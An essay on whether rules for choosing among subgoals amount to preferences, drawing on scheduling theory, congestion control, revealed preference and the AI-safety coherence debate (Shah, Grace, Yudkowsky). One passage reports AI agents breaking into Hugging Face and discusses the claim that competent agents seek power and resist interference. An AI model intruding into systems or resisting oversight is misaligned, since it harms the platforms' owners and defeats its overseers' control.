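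Simon concluded in 1956 that nobody has to assume a utility function for an organism that needs both food and water, or a rate at which it would trade one for the other. An animal that can last two days without water and ten without food will look for water far more often, and will often break off a search for food to do so. It does this because its store of water runs out sooner, which doesn't show that it values water more, since it would die without either.

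Simon later turned the model into a short story, which he reprinted in his autobiography, *Models of my life*. A man called Hugo lives alone in a castle of windowless rooms, a few of which have a meal laid out. When he is hungry, he looks through the glass doors for a table and walks to the first one he sees; otherwise he walks past the food. His diary records that he spends about three hours a day searching, two eating, eight to ten sleeping and ten idle. One afternoon he turns away from a table of rye bread because he has imagined the smell of French bread, and walks on until he finds some. Until then he had only needed meals, but now he passes up one adequate meal for another, and his searches get longer.

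A critic of Simon can still write down a utility function for an animal that only wants enough food. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* uses one in which extra food is worth little to a well-fed animal and a lot to a hungry one. The function helps explain why animals often stay at a patch of food longer than optimal foraging theory predicts. It is a useful description, but it doesn't refute Simon, who said only that an organism doesn't need a utility function to survive in the surroundings he described.

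The difference would show if the animal were only slightly thirsty and passed a pool on its way to food. An animal with simple thresholds would walk on, as Hugo did, while one that weighed a short stop now against a long trip later might drink. Designers of robots that must find their own fuel have faced the same problem. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023) reports that some used an explicit utility criterion to guide such opportunistic behaviour.

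People, too, sometimes seem to switch between options by a simple rule. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, analysed the choices of 198 people who repeatedly picked between a safe and a risky payoff and saw the result each time. One model, which had no utility function, assumed that people tend to repeat a choice if the latest payoff was at least as high as the one before, and to switch otherwise. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this model averaged 723, while the best of four learning models with utility functions averaged 1,195. The simple rule starts from the person's previous choice and the learning models don't, so habit could explain part of the gap. The rule also still needs a ranking, though not weights, because it assumes that more money is better than less.

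### Deadlines and overload

Simon's organism has plenty of time to spare. The computers that control aircraft and factories often don't, and in 1973 C. L. Liu and James Layland worked out how fully a single processor could be loaded before it missed deadlines. They considered tasks that recur at fixed intervals, each instance being due when the next one arrives. If task i needs Cᵢ milliseconds of work every Tᵢ milliseconds, then earliest deadline first meets every deadline exactly when

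C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ 1,

that is, when the work fits into the time at all. (They assumed that the processor can interrupt one task for another at no cost.)

Suppose one task needs 2 milliseconds of processor time in every 5 and another needs 4 in every 7. Together they use about 97 per cent of the processor's time. If the first task always has priority, the second has had only 3 of its 4 milliseconds when its deadline arrives at 7. If the second always has priority, the first has had only 1 of its 2 milliseconds by its deadline at 5. The earliest-deadline-first rule completes both on time because it runs the first task at the start but makes it wait at 5 milliseconds, when the second has the nearer deadline. The scheduler succeeds here only because it has no fixed order of priority between the two tasks.

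The proof that the rule works doesn't depend on what the jobs are worth either. If a schedule meets every deadline but at some moment the processor works on one job while another due sooner is waiting, that slice of time can be swapped with a later slice spent on the job due sooner. The job due sooner then runs earlier, and the other job moves to a slice that still ends before the sooner deadline, and therefore before its own. Repeating such swaps turns any successful schedule into the one that earliest deadline first would produce.

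When there is time for everything, the order of work reveals very little about what anyone cares about. A manager who cares a hundred times more about an aisle due to be clear by ten than about a parcel due at 9.20 can still be happy for the parcel to go first.

Overload is a better test, because something has to be late. Suppose a robot starts work at 9.00 with three parcels to deliver, due at 9.10, 9.19 and 9.28, and each delivery takes ten minutes. Under earliest deadline first, the first parcel arrives on time, but the second arrives at 9.20 and the third at 9.30, both late. The robot could have delivered two on time by leaving out either the first parcel or the second. Which one it should leave out depends on what the parcels are worth, but the rule orders them using only their due dates, which don't contain that information.

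When subgoals conflict, a system has to pursue one and not another, but it can do so without comparing what they are worth. It can decide by a date, a coin toss or the order of a list.

One could reply that this is a bad way to run a warehouse, and that competent designers add a measure of each job's worth once overload is possible. E. Douglas Jensen, Douglass Locke and Hideyuki Tokuda did this in their 1985 model of real-time scheduling, where each job has a value function that gives the worth of finishing it at each possible time. The function drops to zero at a strict deadline, but slopes down if the job merely becomes less useful over time. The scheduler is designed to maximize total value. Finding the best schedule can take too long, so their practical versions use shortcuts, such as dropping the jobs with the least value per unit of processing time when overload looks likely.

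If the three parcels are worth 1, 5 and 2 when they arrive on time and nothing when late, the best plan leaves out the first, for a total of 7. If the value of the first parcel rises to 6, the best plan leaves out the second instead, for a total of 8. A scheduler that finds these plans has most of the marks of a preference listed earlier, since it compares results, responds to new information about them, and acts on the comparison.

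The reply is right about good design, and it matters for any agent with more to do than it can manage, which will include most useful agents. But Jensen, Locke and Tokuda had to add value functions because deadline scheduling didn't contain them. Their work shows that a scheduler needs some measure of worth to handle overload well, but many systems that handle it badly are still schedulers.

### Weight and duration

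Even when a scheduler weights jobs by importance, the most important job may not come first. In 1956, Wayne Smith published a rule for ordering jobs on a single machine when each job has a duration and a weight for its importance. The aim is to minimize the weighted sum of finishing times, so that important jobs don't wait long. Smith proved that the best order takes the jobs by weight divided by duration, highest first.

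Let job A have weight 3 and take 1 hour, and let job B have weight 10 and take 5 hours. A's ratio of weight to time is 3 and B's is 2, so the scheduler runs A first. A then finishes after 1 hour and B after 6, for a weighted total of 3 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 63. In the other order, B finishes after 5 hours and A after 6, for a total of 10 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 68. Running A first gives the lower total, even though B matters more than three times as much.

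Each order makes one job wait for the other. Putting A first delays B by one hour, for a weighted delay of 10 × 1 = 10. Putting B first delays A by five hours, for a weighted delay of 3 × 5 = 15. An observer who sees A go first can infer only that A's weight is more than a fifth of B's, and even that requires knowing that the machine follows Smith's rule.

The observer could learn more by changing the durations. If B took three hours instead of five, its ratio would be 3⅓ and it would go first. The order flips when B takes three hours and twenty minutes, and from that point the observer can work out that B's weight is 10/3 of A's. (An efficient pattern of trade-offs may have weights that fit it even if no part of the system stores any.)

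A machine can start with A without considering importance. One that always takes the shortest job would do so, as would one that takes jobs in order of arrival if A came in first. Shortening B to three hours distinguishes these machines from one that follows Smith's rule, which would now start with B. The other two would still start with A, because it is still shorter and still arrived first. Doubling B's weight also distinguishes them, because B's ratio rises to 4 and only Smith's rule puts it first. An observer needs experiments like these to find out whether importance affects the order, and a log of an ordinary working day may not include them.

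### Agents that juggle commitments

BDI agents have to choose at every step which of their commitments, or intentions, to work on, because carrying out one can ruin another. Yao and Logan (2016), in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, give the example of a Mars rover that has to test a rock and upload a picture. Analysing the rock sample overwrites the picture in the rover's memory, and transmitting the picture turns the rover away from the rock. The rover can do both jobs if it collects the sample and compresses the picture before it analyses or transmits anything. It has to switch between the jobs in this way, even though it may look indecisive, because finishing either one before starting the other would ruin the other.

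One established method picks the intention with the lowest coverage, which is the share of possible states of the world in which the agent has a usable plan for that intention's subgoals. If the warehouse robot could clear the aisle in 90 per cent of states but deliver the parcels in only 40 per cent, it would deliver first, before a change in the world made delivery impossible. Urgency here depends on risk instead of a deadline, which makes sense for an agent that is meant to get everything done. The robot would follow the same order if the parcels were worthless.

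At each step, Yao and Logan's own scheduler simulates many ways of interleaving the intentions and scores the results, first by how many goals the agent achieves. It breaks ties by fairness, meaning how close the goals' completion times are to equal. In a fast-changing environment, it breaks ties first by coverage and then by fairness. In their tests, it achieved more goals, or completed them in more even times, than schedulers that took turns among intentions, served the oldest intention first or used coverage alone.

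This scheduler predicts outcomes, ranks them and acts on the ranking, so it satisfies the comparison reading about as well as software can. But Yao and Logan treat all goals as equally important, though they note that a designer could easily change this. The rover ranks "both jobs done" above "one job done" but doesn't rank either the rock or the picture as more important. If it tests the rock first, we still can't infer which job it would give up if it could do only one.

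Other designs rank goals by importance. In *Handling Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance (2009) give each goal its own priority level. The agent goes down the list and adopts each goal that it can achieve together with those it has already adopted. Their example is an agent that wants to be rich, get a PhD and be happy, in that order of priority. The PhD is incompatible with both other goals, so the agent pursues wealth and happiness. If it goes bankrupt and wealth becomes impossible, it switches to the PhD and gives up on happiness, because the PhD ranks higher.

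Khan and Lespérance say that this procedure maximises the agent's utility. It does if each goal is worth more than all the lower goals combined, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the procedure would go wrong whenever wealth conflicted with both lower goals and those were compatible with each other, since together they would be worth 5. A strict order of priority therefore implies that no number of lesser goals can outweigh a greater one, which is quite an extreme claim and may not be what a programmer who only wanted a tidy list intended.

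When the agent adopts a new goal, Khan and Lespérance place it at the bottom of the list. A goal may therefore rank low because it matters little or because it came late, and the agent treats both cases alike. Goals adopted along the way are ordered by arrival, like the tickets in the queue.

### Simple rules that maximise something

A simple rule can carry out a ranking of outcomes. *Sorting and filtering as effective rational choice procedures* (2018) uses Simon's point about the environment to support rational preferences. On a shopping site with the right buttons, a buyer can filter for vegetarian meals, sort by price and take the first result. Because the site does the sorting, the buyer's choice follows a complete and transitive ranking with almost no effort. Such procedures can carry out rankings with a fairly simple logical structure.

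The internet is a much larger example. When too many computers send data through the same link, its queue fills and it starts to drop packets. Van Jacobson introduced the classic rules for handling this in the late 1980s, after a series of network collapses. Under these rules, a sender raises its rate in small steps while its packets get through and halves it when one goes missing. The sender has no information about how many others share the link or what they need.

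About a decade later, the mathematician Frank Kelly and the engineer Steven Low, each working with colleagues, showed that rules of this kind solve an optimisation problem. If flow r sends at rate xᵣ, the rates settle where they maximise

U₁(x₁) + U₂(x₂) + … + Uₙ(xₙ),

subject to no link carrying more than its capacity. The form of each utility function Uᵣ follows from the rule that the sender uses. Lost packets or delays work like a price, which rises when a link is crowded. In one of Kelly's schemes, each sender has a weight w and adjusts its rate until rate times price equals w. That is the point at which w log x − price × x is highest, so the senders jointly maximise a weighted sum of logarithms without anyone calculating it.

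Two links in a row each have a capacity of 300 megabits per second. One long flow crosses both, and each link also carries its own short flow. With equal weights, Kelly's scheme gives the long flow 100 megabits per second and each short flow 200. Shutting out the long flow and giving each short flow 300 would maximize total traffic, while an equal split would give all three flows 150. The scheme's allocation falls between these two, and the utility function predicts how it will change if somebody upgrades one of the links.

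This utility function is much better than the one that scored the rota's histories 1 or 0, because it ranges over recognisable outcomes and makes predictions about networks nobody has built yet. On the description reading, the network clearly has preferences about how to divide its capacity.

But it is hard to say whose utility this is. Users seem the natural candidates, and in Kelly's scheme they could choose their own weights by deciding how much to pay. Ordinary senders don't give users this choice, so a surgeon's video link and a film download get the same function. Under the classic rules, when losses are rare, that function is roughly −1/(T²x), where x is the sending rate and T is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. A sender with twice the delay gets about half the rate on a shared link. This happens because a distant sender receives acknowledgements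 less often and so raises its rate more slowly, not because anyone decided that its data should count for less.

The sending programs are no better candidates. Each one stores a rate, or something equivalent, and changes it when packets arrive or go missing, but none of them represents the total. Low and other engineers have since worked in the opposite direction, choosing a utility function first and deriving the sender's rule from it. In that case the engineers have the preference for one division of the network over another, and the program they write still only raises and lowers its rate.

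## Whether every arbitration rule maximises some utility function

We can write a utility function like the rota's, which scored histories 1 or 0, for any policy. Rohin Shah (2018) applied this to AI risk in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, arguing that if every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, we learn nothing about what an advanced AI system will do from the fact that it maximises one.

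### Shah's construction

Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. For any given policy, Shah sets U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both perfectly maximise a utility function of this kind, though neither seems to want anything.

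The step-by-step scoring goes wrong if the robot can stop working for good. Suppose the rota allows too little charging, so the battery dies after six slots and the robot scores 6. If it spent one delivery slot charging instead, it would lose a point but might run for 24 slots and score 23. A commenter on the post fixed this by awarding no points after the first departure from the policy. Following the rota still scores 6, but leaving it to charge now scores at most 5. Shah replied that he had assumed an agent that never stops.

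An arbitration rule might toss a coin between delivering and clearing. The expected utility of the toss is an average of the utilities of its possible results, so no utility function can make tossing strictly better than both delivering and clearing. A function can make all three tie, or someone can wait for the coin to land and then assign a utility of 1 to whatever happened. So every arbitration rule maximises some utility function if ties count, but for a random rule the function doesn't specify the odds of each result.

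The utility function describes the rota completely but adds no information to it. If the engineers give the robot a fourth job, sweeping, they can't use U to find out whether sweeping will get a slot, because they must already know what the policy does in the new histories to write down U for them.

Utility functions are useful when they are shorter than the behaviour they describe. A record of choices between the robot's eight outcomes has 28 entries, one for each pair, but if the choices are transitive, a list of the eight outcomes in order is enough. There are infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, but if the choices between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, eight numbers are enough to describe them all. Shah's function is no shorter than the behaviour it describes, because it contains the whole policy.

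### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Engineers who try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour have the same problem. In "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that an agent behaves optimally and looked for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. A reward of zero in every state always fits, because it makes every policy optimal, including the rota and the coin toss. Ng and Russell therefore added their own criteria for choosing a reward function. They favoured rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and rewards that were small or zero in most states.

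Real agents also make mistakes, so an observer has to infer how the agent plans as well as what it is after. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018). They treated a planner as anything that turns a reward function into a policy. At least three pairings of planner and reward produce the rota:

- a perfect planner, with a reward for keeping to the rota;
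- a planner that ignores its reward and runs the rota anyway, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always does the worst thing possible, with a penalty for keeping to the rota.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't rule out pairings like these by assuming that the true pairing is the simplest, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. Given the shortest program for a pairing that produces the observed policy, a few extra lines can run its planner on its reward to get the policy. A few more turn the policy into any of the three pairings above. These extra lines are fixed, so all three pairings are within a constant length of the shortest one, however complicated the agent is.

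They suspected that the pairing we would call correct for a human is much longer, because it records which actions were mistakes and the policy doesn't. An observer needs further assumptions to find it, such as what a mistake looks like. Engineers can supply some of these assumptions for a warehouse robot by reading its code.

### Counting only outcomes

Shah argues that every behaviour maximises some utility function, so maximising one implies nothing about behaviour. The most direct way to challenge the first claim is to exclude functions that score actions. Utility would then depend only on the state of the world, such as where the parcels are and how full the battery is, and the twitching robot would get no utility for twitching.

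This restriction matters for the warehouse robot when it can reach the same results on two occasions. Suppose that on both Monday and Tuesday, with twenty minutes left before closing, it can finish the parcels or clear the aisle but not both. The rota puts it on the aisle on Monday, but on the parcels on Tuesday because it started twenty minutes late. No function of the state at closing time can rate a clear aisle with parcels waiting both above and below a blocked aisle with no parcels waiting. It could rate them equally, but a function that rates everything equally fits every robot, like the reward of zero. The restriction works only if it also excludes ties of this kind.

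Shah accepts that such functions have content, but he wants a reason to believe that an AI system will have one, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies equally well if the "outcomes" are whole histories. He also points out that a function of momentary states can't capture everything people care about. A customer may want a fragile parcel never to have been upside down, and a snapshot of the loading bay may not show whether it was.

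### The shortest description

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted the construction but thought it missed a connection. He proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot perfectly. One that models the world and works out which twitches have the best consequences is much longer and predicts no better. The choice of programming language can change such comparisons, but only by a fixed amount.

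By this standard the rota robot isn't goal-directed, since its clock and counter can be described in a few lines. A robot that weighs lateness against the risk of stranding probably is goal-directed, at least if it works in many buildings, because a list of everything it does in each building would be far longer than a description of its goal and a map.

Fernandez also offered a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as goal-directed is your best way to predict it. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance and, like it, depends on the observer. Shah objected that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted things, and this gives them no reason to fear that laptops will take over. Another reader raised a practical problem with the whole proposal. To find the best description of a new design, we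 have to work out how it will behave, and by then we can check directly whether it will do anything dangerous.

The fixed amount is a bigger problem than it looks. A program can store the rota, give 1 to the scheduled job and 0 to the others, and then pick the job with the highest score. This program has the form of an expected utility maximiser but is only a line or two longer than the bare rota. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof uses the same short construction. Fernandez's rival program is long because its utility function scores consequences, so it has to model the world. Requiring a short description therefore helps mainly when the utility function is also restricted to outcomes.

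### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that even if consistency rules out no behaviour, it can make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argued that finding a utility function that fits a creature's movements doesn't show that the creature is consistent, because consistency depends on its internal preferences and beliefs.

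One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and later takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it contains a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, then it has wasted money by its own standards. Both the program and its makers then have a reason to change it, and more consistent competitors may replace it.

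Grace uses two couples in parked cars to illustrate what can be happening inside an agent. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, so neither person will let the car move. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off eventually. Similarly, a warehouse robot can stand still because it has nothing to do or because its delivery and clearing modules cancel each other out.

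Grace expects such reforms to leave a creature's preferences close to what they were. If it treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to prefer one elaborate sequence of swaps. It will also waste less effort, which makes it better at reaching outcomes. She doesn't know how strong the pressure to become consistent is, and notes that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

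In the discussion under Grace's essay, Richard Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be internally coherent. When Grace says what would count as an internal preference, she appeals to a tendency to favour some outcomes across many circumstances, which is a fact about behaviour. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a computer game, which are related to health, but a surgeon who tried to design a liver to maximise them would go badly wrong. The objection seems strong for neural networks. It has less force against Grace's view of a robot with readable code, in which engineers can find the conflicting modules.

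Shah largely agreed with Grace once they had separated two steps. Pressure towards coherence may turn something with weak goals into something with strong ones, but Shah had been arguing against the step from being intelligent to having goals at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise says the pressure applies only to something that is already at least minimally goal-directed.

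This pressure applies to only some arbitration mechanisms. The robot that ranked jobs by battery level, lateness and driving distance in turn is subject to it because its comparisons conflict. The rota robot makes no comparisons, so it faces no pressure from within. Its engineers may replace the rota if they care about parcels, but that pressure comes from their preferences.

### What training adds

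The dispute resumed in the comments under Shah's post in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. A commenter argued that Shah had missed how the original argument works. In theory, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay to trade in a circle. In practice, reinforcement learning scores an agent on later outcomes, so circular strategies score poorly, and evolution treats organisms in much the same way. An agent could in principle prefer histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. The commenter cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

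A reply split the argument into two claims. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, which still has to be explained. The second is that highly competent agents to which outcomes matter will seek power and resist interference. Shah's point was that the second claim is no use without the first. Training can make outcomes matter to an agent, and the reply accepted that developers already train AI systems in ways that do this, especially on tasks where a program can check the answer.

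The reply seems right. The commenter gave a good reason to expect powerful AI systems to care about outcomes, and people worried about such systems can rely on it. But that reason comes from how developers train these systems, not from any theorem about consistent choice.

The argument from training also does not cover every arbitration mechanism, since some, such as a handwritten rota, are not trained. Even in a trained robot, low scores remove only the habits that lower the score during training. On a quiet day, a robot that takes turns among its jobs finishes them all and scores as well as one that weighs them against each other. Quiet days therefore create no training pressure to replace turn-taking with weighing, though days with too many parcels do.

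### Choices that one ranking can't explain

Shah has accepted that maximising expected utility is not an empty description if it must also cover what a system would do in other circumstances. The ranking reading has a similar requirement, because a single ranking of the jobs must fit the robot's choices from different lists. Engineers could test this by offering the robot every possible list of two or three jobs and recording what it picks.

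| Jobs on the list | Job the robot picks |
|---|---|
| Charge, deliver | Charge |
| Deliver, clear | Deliver |
| Clear, charge | Clear |
| Charge, deliver, clear | Clear |

The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out reversals between two available jobs. The robot's choices from the three two-job lists can't break it, because each pair appears only once. Houthakker's strong axiom extends the rule to chains. If the robot picks charging over delivering and delivering over clearing, it must not pick clearing when charging is available. The robot does pick clearing over charging, so its choices between pairs already break the strong axiom.

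The robot's choice from the list of all three jobs also breaks the weak axiom, because it picks clearing after earlier choosing delivering over clearing. Any other pick would have broken the axiom too, since each job loses to one of the others in a pair. The strong axiom therefore matters most to an observer who has only part of the record.

There are 24 ways to fill in the right-hand column, and only six of them fit a single ranking. Interpreting the choices as a single ranking therefore rules out the other 18, whereas Shah's construction fits all 24.

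Economists have a similar test for choosers that divide a budget. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends it for evaluating and training language models, since a program can check for consistency without knowing any right answers. Suppose the robot can use 12 per cent of its battery each day to move parcels and pallets. On Monday a parcel uses 1 per cent and a pallet 2. On Tuesday these figures are reversed. The robot moves two parcels and five pallets on Monday, then five parcels and two pallets on Tuesday. On each day it could have done the other day's work with 9 per cent and used the remaining 3 per cent to move more. If more work is better, no utility function fits its choices on both days.

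This breaks the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Under that axiom, if a chooser's decisions rank bundle A at least as high as bundle B, directly or through a chain, then A must not have been strictly cheaper than B on the day the chooser picked B. Afriat's theorem guarantees that any record that satisfies the axiom fits some well-behaved utility function. Andrews also describes an index of how closely a record satisfies the axiom, which is 1 for a consistent record and 9/12 = 0.75 for this robot. He cites results in which GPT-3.5, an early language model, averaged above 0.997 on simple budgeting tasks.

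A robot that takes turns between two jobs can pass this test even if it stores only an instruction to give each job half the battery budget. It might move six parcels and three pallets on Monday, then three parcels and six pallets on Tuesday. Doing Tuesday's work on Monday would have taken 125 per cent of the budget, and so would doing Monday's work on Tuesday. However much energy each parcel or pallet takes, an equal split maximises log(parcels) + log(pallets). From this function we can also predict that doubling the energy needed per parcel will halve the number of parcels moved and leave the number of pallets unchanged.

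### Filters and several rankings

A record of choices that fits no single ranking may still come from an orderly procedure. In "Sequentially Rationalizable Choice" (2007), the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied choosers that apply two comparisons in a fixed order. A chooser uses the first comparison to remove some options and the second to pick from the rest.

Two filters of this kind produce all the choices in the robot's record. Charging would leave its battery at 100 per cent, clearing the aisle at 25 and delivering the parcels at 10. The robot first drops any job that would leave the battery more than 80 points lower than another job on the list would. It then picks the remaining job with the earliest deadline, which is 9.20 for delivering, 9.40 for clearing and 10.00 for charging. The first filter therefore drops delivering whenever charging is also on the list, and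 the deadlines decide among the jobs that remain. With all three jobs on the list, the robot drops delivering and then picks clearing over charging because its deadline is earlier.

The cycle comes from the first filter, which compares jobs with one another. If the robot instead dropped any job that would leave the battery below 15 per cent, it would always rank clearing first, charging second and delivering last. A small change in a safety rule can therefore determine whether a robot counts as having preferences under the ranking reading.

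Manzini and Mariotti's two-filter model doesn't fit every pattern of choice. If a chooser picks one option over each of the others in pairs, the model requires it to pick that option from the full list too. The person who always takes the second-largest piece of cake breaks this condition, because they pick the smallest of three pieces over each of the others in pairs but take the middle one when offered all three. With three jobs, there are 24 possible records of choices from each pair and from all three, and the model fits 12 of them.

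In "Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales" (2002), Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler allowed several complete rankings, as long as each choice is the best option on the list according to at least one of them. For the robot, a ranking that puts clearing first, charging second and delivering third explains three of the four picks, and a ranking with delivering first explains the other.

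N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any record with N jobs, so two are enough for three jobs. The rankings all have the same job second, one that the robot doesn't pick from the full list. Each of the other N − 1 jobs comes first in one ranking, and that ranking explains the robot's picks of that job. When the robot picks the job ranked second, the list isn't the full one, so some other job must be missing, and the ranking with the missing job first explains the pick.

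So saying that a robot with three jobs has two rankings tells us very little. Two rankings would be a striking discovery for a robot with fifty jobs, because Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler showed that, as the number of options grows, nearly all possible records need the full N − 1 rankings. An observer would still want to know what makes the robot switch from one ranking to the other. The robot in the table might switch whenever charging is off the list, and the engineers could test that by adding new jobs.

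### Rewards on states and actions

Shah's function takes the whole history as its input. Reinforcement learning usually uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. For each, it shows that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture. It also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

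Suppose a robot passes two doors and can either deliver or clear at each. Its engineers want it to do a different job at each door, in either order. If delivering at the first door and clearing at the second is optimal, and so is the reverse, then delivering must be a best action at both doors. A robot that delivers at both therefore earns as much reward as one that does what the engineers want.

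The same reasoning applies to taking turns. If the robot's state covers its position, its battery and the waiting jobs but not whose turn it is, a robot following the rota will deliver on one occasion and clear on another in the same state. Any Markov reward under which the rota is optimal makes both actions best in that state, so a robot that always delivers there does just as well, and taking turns is never the only optimal behaviour. Once the engineers add the counter to the state, they can make it the only optimal behaviour by awarding a point for doing the job whose turn it is.

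Much therefore depends on what counts as the state. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, point out that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning construct their own states, which may never contain everything that affects what happens next. So whether a Markov reward can single out a trained robot's turn-taking may depend on whether the robot's learned state tracks the turns.

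### Which rules pass

The table compares five rules, with the jobs described simply as charging, delivering and clearing.

| Rule | Maximises a utility function over histories | Follows one ranking of the jobs | A Markov reward can require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earliest deadline first | Yes | Only while the order of the deadlines stays the same | Yes, if the state includes the deadlines |
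| Taking turns | Yes | No | Yes, if the state includes the counter |
| The two filters above | Yes | No | Yes, if the state includes the list of jobs |
| Tossing a coin | Only as a tie | No | No |

Only fixed priority passes every test unconditionally, and it can be just a list that a programmer typed in. The robot with two filters predicts how much charge each job will leave, which isn't needed to follow a fixed list, but its choices fit no single ranking.

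## Consistent trade-offs, money pumps and gaps in the ranking

A robot whose choices between two jobs change from day to day may get less done than it could have. This waste is the main reason people give for expecting capable systems to make consistent trade-offs. It is a strong reason when a system pursues quantities, such as parcels delivered or lives saved, but a much weaker reason to think that a system must rank every pair of outcomes.

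### A price for each subgoal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argues from waste in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His example is a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million and a long list of ways to spend it. A liver transplant for a five-year-old boy costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves a hundred. (Robert comes from an experiment published in 2000, in which most people were angry with him for even weighing the boy's life against the money.)

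Suppose Robert cares only about how many people live. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, reversing both decisions would save two more people and leave him with $900,000. Once he has run out of such swaps, his decisions fit some price per life, say $500,000. He accepts the options that cost less than that per life and rejects the ones that cost more. He need not have a figure in mind, and may find the idea of pricing a life repellent. He may just have kept moving money between options until he couldn't find a way to save anyone else.

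Robert's choices often narrow the price only to a range. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, and nothing on his list falls in between, then any price between those two figures fits his choices. Large programmes can also make the price harder to infer. Robert has to reject a programme that saves 100,000 people for $200 million because he can't afford it, even though it costs only $2,000 per life.

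The same reasoning works for a robot with two subgoals, delivering ordinary parcels and delivering urgent ones. In zone 1 of the warehouse, it gives up six ordinary parcels to deliver two urgent ones. In zone 2, it could give up three ordinary parcels to deliver three urgent ones, but doesn't. Its choice in zone 1 makes sense only if an urgent parcel is worth at least three ordinary ones, but its choice in zone 2 makes sense only if an urgent parcel is worth at most one ordinary parcel.

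If the robot reversed both choices, it would deliver six more ordinary parcels and two fewer urgent ones in zone 1, and three fewer ordinary parcels and three more urgent ones in zone 2. Overall, it would deliver three more ordinary parcels and one more urgent one. This is an improvement no matter how much more an urgent parcel matters than an ordinary one.

### When weights exist

A standard theorem in optimisation extends this to any number of subgoals. Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts of each subgoal that a plan achieves. A plan is efficient if no other possible plan achieves more of one subgoal without achieving less of another. The set of possible plans is convex if the robot can also achieve any average of two plans in the set. For every efficient plan in a convex set, there are weights w₁ to wₙ, none negative and at least one positive, for which that plan maximises

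w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

With two subgoals, we can draw the proof as a graph, with ordinary parcels on one axis, urgent parcels on the other, and an efficient plan as a point. Any plan that does better on both counts would lie above and to the right of the point, and no such plan is possible. The regions of possible plans and better plans are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line through the point separates them. The slope of the line gives the weights. Neither weight is negative, because a line that sloped upwards would cut through the region of better plans.

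The theorem holds however the robot arrived at its plan. Engineers might have adjusted a table of instructions by trial and error until no further change helped. Weights would still fit the resulting plan, even though nobody chose them and the robot doesn't store them.

Without convexity, the weights may not exist. Suppose the robot has only three plans for the day: ten ordinary parcels, ten urgent parcels, or four of each. Four of each is efficient, because each of the other plans delivers none of one kind. But with weights w and v it scores 4(w + v), while the better of the other two scores at least 5(w + v), so no weights make it the best plan. If the robot can alternate between the other two plans, it averages five of each per day, and four of each becomes wasteful. On a single day, though, four of each is a sensible choice, and it fits a consistent ranking that scores each plan by the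 smaller of its two parcel counts.

The weights also depend on which deliveries are possible, so they may not describe anything lasting about the robot. Suppose a robot always delivers equal numbers of urgent and ordinary parcels. On Monday it has time for 24 ordinary parcels, and an urgent one takes as long as three ordinary ones, so it delivers six of each. This plan is optimal only if an urgent parcel counts as much as three ordinary ones. On Tuesday both kinds take the same time, so the robot delivers twelve of each, which is optimal only if they count equally. The robot follows the same rule on both days, and the weights reflect only how long the parcels take.

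Whether this robot wastes anything depends on whether we judge each day separately or both days together. Its plan for each day is efficient. But over the two days it delivers 18 parcels of each kind, when it could have delivered 24 of each by delivering only ordinary parcels on Monday and only urgent ones on Tuesday. Monday's urgent customers would probably not consider that an improvement, because they would have to wait at least until Tuesday.

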